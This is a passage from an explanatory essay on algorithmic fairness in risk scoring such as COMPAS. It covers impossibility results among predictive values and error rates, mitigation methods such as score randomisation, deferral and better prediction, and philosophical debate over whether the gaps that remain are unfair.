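The identities used so far also rule out equalizing any three of selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR. Each of the five possible triples must therefore include equal accuracy or treatment equality. Jiang and Dobriban's three constraints are one of the impossible triples, because equal PPVs and FORs produce unequal TPRs unless FOR is zero. A classifier could satisfy them only within a tolerance or by predicting a positive for everyone who has the outcome.

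Like the counts by Bell and colleagues, this result concerns the numbers in a confusion matrix, so a pair that is arithmetically possible may still be unachievable with a particular score.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A less demanding goal is to keep the score calibrated in each group and equalize only one error rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that this is often possible, but only by making predictions worse for one group. This result again uses generalized error rates, which are based on average scores instead of labels.

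The method leaves the scores of the group with the higher error rate alone. In the other group, it chooses some people at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because people chosen at random have the outcome at the base rate. The share of people whose scores it must replace is:

α = (rate to match − current rate) / (rate if everyone had the base rate as a score − current rate)

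Suppose one group has a generalized false negative rate of 40%, and a second group has a rate of 30% and a base rate of 40%. If everyone in the second group had a score of 0.4, its generalized false negative rate would be 1 − 0.4, or 60%. To raise that group's rate from 30% to 40%, the method must replace (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or a third, of its scores with 0.4.

*On Fairness and Calibration* raises two objections to this method. The method equalizes the error rate without helping anyone in the group with more errors, and it withholds useful information from randomly chosen people. A different algorithm might spread the harm more evenly, but the paper proves that no calibrated alternative can have fewer errors if the original scores cannot be improved.

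In experiments on income data, the method equalized the generalized false negative rates of men and women but widened the difference in false positive rates. On heart disease data, it equalized a weighted combination of both error rates with little change, because the groups' values were already similar. On COMPAS, it could not equalize the generalized false positive rates of white and Black defendants, because even giving every white defendant the white base rate as a score would have left their rate below that of Black defendants.

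The method can also raise a group's FOR once someone applies a cutoff. In the example above, a cutoff of 0.5 would label everyone whose score became 0.4 as negative. The group's PPV would stay the same, because those who keep their scores are a random sample, but its FOR would rise towards 40%.

### Deferring some decisions

A classifier can also leave some cases undecided and pass them to a person or a further test. Canetti and colleagues show that this can equalize PPV, FOR, TPR and FPR among the remaining cases, even when base rates differ.

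The method defers people until the rest of each group has the same distribution of scores. If the scores are calibrated, any shared cutoff then equalizes all four rates. Groups A and B from the three-score example would divide like this:

| Score | A, decided | A, deferred | B, decided | B, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

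The base rate among the 700 decided cases is 50% in each group. If scores of 0.5 and 0.8 receive the positive label, both groups have a PPV of 62%, a FOR of 20%, a TPR of 89% and an FPR of 54%.

Of the 300 people deferred in group A, 70% have the outcome, compared with 20% of the 300 deferred in group B. This 50-point gap is larger than the 15-point gap between the original base rates, so whoever decides the deferred cases faces a harder version of the same problem.

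Canetti and colleagues tested three ways of deferring decisions, using data on 5,278 COMPAS defendants. Deferring the same share of Black and white defendants left about 25% of all cases undecided. Deferring only white defendants also left about 25% of all cases undecided, but these included 67% of white defendants. Deferring only Black defendants left 36% of all cases undecided.

In all three versions, most of the people whose cases were deferred had very high or very low scores, for which the classifier was relatively confident. Deferral is usually meant to send uncertain cases to someone with more information. The simpler method that roughly equalized only PPV and FOR does this, using two cutoffs per group and deferring the uncertain cases between them. It left fewer than 20% of the COMPAS cases undecided.

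The equal error rates can also mislead because they leave out everyone whose decision is deferred. Suppose a classifier gives the positive label to half the people who do not have the outcome. Its false positive rate among decided cases is 50% if it gives the rest the negative label, but 100% if it defers them all.

Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process, including the later decisions, still cannot equalize all four rates unless it makes no errors. Deferral can also do harm itself, for example if a defendant stays in jail until another hearing. It is most useful when the second decision is much more accurate than the first, which may be true of a follow-up medical test but may not be true of a judge reviewing a bail case.

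### Better prediction

All the methods so far work with a fixed score. More accurate scores reduce the conflict itself, because TPR moves towards 100% and FPR towards 0%, which moves PPV towards 100% and FOR towards 0% in every group. The formula for the smallest tolerance shows how much accuracy would help on data with COMPAS's base rates. The last two rows assume that the classifier is equally accurate for people with and without the outcome:

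| Accuracy | Smallest tolerance for all four gaps |
|---|---|
| 65% (COMPAS) | 8.4 points |
| 80% | 4.9 points |
| 90% | 2.5 points |

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend looking for such improvements before constraining a model. They divide the difference in error between groups into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- **Bias:** The type of model fits one group better than another. A more flexible model may help.
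- **Variance:** The model depends too much on which people happened to be in the training data, often because one group is small. More training data may help.
- **Noise:** The available features predict the outcome less well in one group. Only new features can help without making predictions worse for someone.

For models trained on the Adult census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. The error rates themselves also fell. But more data alone would not have closed the gaps, because extrapolating the trend to unlimited data still left differences of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

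Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with large differences to find where new features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. They suggest that the features explain less about the salaries of female managers, and that more detailed job categories could reduce the difference.

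These experiments measured error rates, not PPV or FOR, so the effect on the predictive gaps must be calculated from the odds formulas. The gaps do not always shrink steadily as a classifier improves, especially when the outcome is rare. In the earlier example with base rates of 10% and 5%, labels assigned at random would give a PPV gap of only 5 points, but a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% gave a gap of 18. The gap is still 8 points at a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and it falls to 1 point only at 99.9% and 0.1%.

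## Does a remaining gap show that the classifier is unfair?

A PPV or FOR gap that survives mitigation does not by itself prove unfairness, because it can appear even when everyone faces the same standard. Some researchers still consider it wrong for the same label to be stronger evidence in one group than in another. Others care more about unequal error rates, and still others distrust both measures.

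### Unequal evidence

The case for equal predictive values starts with how decision-makers use predictions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that when a score is miscalibrated by group, a decision-maker who cares about the outcome has an incentive to treat people differently by group. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, gives the example of a score for college applicants. If 70% of men with a score of 7 would graduate but only 60% of women with that score would, an admissions committee has a reason to prefer the men.

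A label with unequal predictive values creates the same incentive. A judge who knows that COMPAS's higher-risk label is less reliable for women has a reason to give it less weight when the defendant is a woman, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports anecdotal evidence that some judges do.

However, the argument is stronger for scores than for labels. If a score is calibrated within each group, a judge who sees the score learns nothing more from group membership. Showing the judge the score therefore removes the incentive to consider group membership when a gap comes only from the cutoff, but not when it comes partly from miscalibration, as it does for women.

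Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses this point to reject the common claim that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for different people. In COMPAS, for example, the PPV gap is much wider by sex than by race, so a judge cannot infer from near-parity by race how reliable the higher-risk label is for a Black woman.

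Unequal predictive values can also be harmless. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black residents. Missing a house could poison children, and treatment is cheap, so the system gives every house the top score. The PPV gap then equals the base-rate gap, but no homeowner has a reasonable complaint. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that violating group calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so a verdict about one example may not apply to another.

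### Who bears the mistakes

Defenders of equal error rates start with the person who receives the label. Two defendants who would both stay free of arrest seem to have the same claim to release, but COMPAS labeled Black defendants in this group higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If future offending is what justifies detention, this principle requires equal error rates.

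Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's main example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and a false positive is a B for a paper that deserved an A:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
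| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong Bs as a share of Bs given | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong Bs as a share of papers that deserve an A (FPR) | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about the treatment of his section, because a B has the same 20% chance of being wrong in both. The argument has three steps:

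1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to the other group.
2. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on that rate.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to the group.

Long also objects that equal rates would require the teacher to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1 for reasons unrelated to the papers. If a court gave high-risk defendants money instead of detaining them, equal false positive rates would require a stricter standard for Black defendants, who would then receive less help than white defendants with the same risk.

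The principle of Loi and colleagues suggests a reply to the first step. Long calculates Filbert's risk from the grade he received, while the principle compares students whose papers deserved an A. In section 2, 40% of those students got a B, compared with 10% in section 1. A student who knew only that her paper deserved an A would therefore have a reason to prefer section 1.

The answer depends on whether we should compare people about whom the decision-maker has the same evidence or people who deserve the same outcome. Long accepts the second comparison when the decision-maker knows who deserves what, as in a lottery among people who all qualify for a trip. But a judge does not know who will reoffend, so to equalize false positive rates, the judge would have to treat some defendants differently even though the evidence about them is the same.

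Long's example is no better as a defence of predictive parity. In section 1, 2 of the 20 As went to papers that deserved a B, compared with 4 of the 10 As in section 2. An employer who knew this would trust an A from section 2 less, so the FOR gap is grounds for a different complaint from Filbert's section. Suppose instead that the teacher misgrades one in five A-quality papers and one in five B-quality papers in both sections. The error rates are then equal, but 33% of the Bs are wrong in section 1 and 11% in section 2, a PPV gap of 22 points. Despite that gap, the teacher doesn't seem to have wronged section 1.

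### One standard, different averages

Infra-marginality is a reason to distrust both kinds of gap as evidence of unfairness. Simoiu and colleagues imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. This 25-point PPV gap arises even though officers apply the same threshold to everyone, because the white drivers they search are further above it.

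Even the direction of a gap can mislead. In another example, officers search 71% of drivers in a red group and find contraband on 39% of those searched, while they search 64% of drivers in a blue group and find it on 44%. By both measures, officers seem harsher on red drivers, and they are if their search thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue ones. But if risk varies more among blue drivers, thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones can produce the same figures, even though officers are then harsher on blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that discrimination could cause this difference in how much risk varies, because innocent drivers who expect unfair treatment may act as nervously as guilty ones.

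*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* extends this criticism to every measure based on a confusion matrix, including PPV and FOR. On this view, fairness depends on whether people near the cutoff face the same standard, and equalizing outcome rates can undermine that standard. In one hypothetical case, a decision-maker sets risk bands so that each has the same outcome rate in both groups, but then detains some members of one group while releasing equally risky members of the other.

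Equal error rates can be just as misleading. Suppose police begin arresting many low-risk people from one group for minor drug offences, and judges release them before trial. The group is worse off, but its false positive rate falls because the group's defendants now include more people who would not reoffend. Its FOR would probably fall too, since the newly released people are low-risk. Worse predictions can also lower the false positive rate. In the Broward County data on violent arrests, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* equalized false positive rates at a fixed cutoff by making the scores for Black defendants barely better than guesses.

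A single cutoff does not guarantee fairness either. A bank could base its credit scores only on an applicant's neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank could still use them to reject creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. The case for a single cutoff therefore depends on using the relevant information and measuring the outcome properly.

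### Coins and people

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair algorithm can have large gaps even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

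Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, half the people in each room get heads:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that equal PPV, equal FOR and equal error rates cannot be necessary for fairness. Of the 11 criteria Hedden considers, calibration within groups is the only one not ruled out as a necessary condition.

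Hedden still accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and has been a basis for oppression. Hedden also expects risks to be more similar between real groups with equal base rates than between these two rooms.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the coin example leaves out a moral problem with most predictions about people, which is that they are based on what other people did. COMPAS, for example, estimates a defendant's risk from the behavior of other defendants, whereas a coin's label describes that coin. Viganò and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so it needs a justification. Preventing serious harm might justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups. Equalized odds could then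 be necessary for fairness in predictions learned from other people, even if it is unnecessary for coins.

Fleisher answers with a modified example in which a factory makes the coins in batches and each coin's label comes from tosses of other coins in the same batch. The predictions still seem fair, even though they depend on other cases. Viganò and colleagues could respond that people, unlike coins, have a claim to individual treatment. Even so, their argument shows only that some group criterion might be necessary. They do not claim to know which one, so the argument does not establish that a PPV or FOR gap is unfair.

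Fleisher proposes treating each criterion as evidence that other facts can outweigh. This approach fits the COMPAS results well. The PPV gap between men and women is good evidence of a problem because women reoffended less often than men at every score. The smaller gap by race is weaker evidence because a cutoff can produce a gap of that size even when the scores are calibrated.

### Base rates shaped by injustice

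The arithmetic of base rates limits what a mitigator can do with a given dataset, but it does not explain why the groups differ. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) contrast two explanations from economics. In some models, groups differ because of outside causes such as historical discrimination. In others, the groups start out identical, and beliefs about them become self-fulfilling. For example, if employers expect one group to be less skilled and rarely hire from it, its members have less reason to invest in skills.

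Patty and Penn also discuss traffic cameras in Chicago. In 2020, households in majority-Black ZIP codes received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. The cameras do not detect race, and Patty and Penn suggest that differences in speed limits and driving conditions may explain the disparity. A model trained on the tickets could predict them accurately, but the city could change the base rates by changing its roads.

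*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* agrees that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but argues that it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for estimating current risk accurately. An estimate can be accurate even when the conditions behind it are unjust, and adjusting labels would not resolve the complaint of a group that faces those conditions. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, therefore recommends studying how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups. According to Kasy, most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers rather than those of disadvantaged groups.

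### When the gap will not close

For someone who objects to unequal evidence, the remedy depends on whether the gap comes from the score or from the cutoff. If it comes from the score, better calibration can address it, but may require using group membership. Wisconsin, for example, uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016. If the gap comes from the cutoff, the developer can report calibrated scores instead of labels.

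Someone who prioritizes error rates has a reason to change the target of mitigation and accept a predictive gap. But they still have to deal with the incentive the gap creates, because a judge who knows about it may start to treat the same label differently by race or sex.

On the infra-marginal view, the gap can stay if the risk estimates are sound and the cutoff reflects how bad each kind of error actually is, and the remaining work is to improve the predictions. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, on well-behaved data and within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to applying a single threshold to people's true risks. Changing the predicted outcome may also help. For example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* suggests predicting only arrests for violent crime to reduce the effect of unequal policing.

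Hedden would often change the decision or the conditions around it instead of the algorithm. He compares this to a congestion charge that costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but Hedden would prefer to keep the charge and cut their taxes. A government could likewise reform bail or reduce the inequality behind the base rates. A company that only sells the software can do neither, and Hedden accepts that changing even a fair algorithm may then be the best available option.

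The decision also determines whom a smaller gap would help. Closing either gap on COMPAS means giving the higher-risk label to more Black defendants. This burdens them if the label leads to detention, but could benefit them if it leads to free counselling. Long argues that abolishing a procedure is sometimes the fairest choice, and that this is plausibly true of most pretrial detention.
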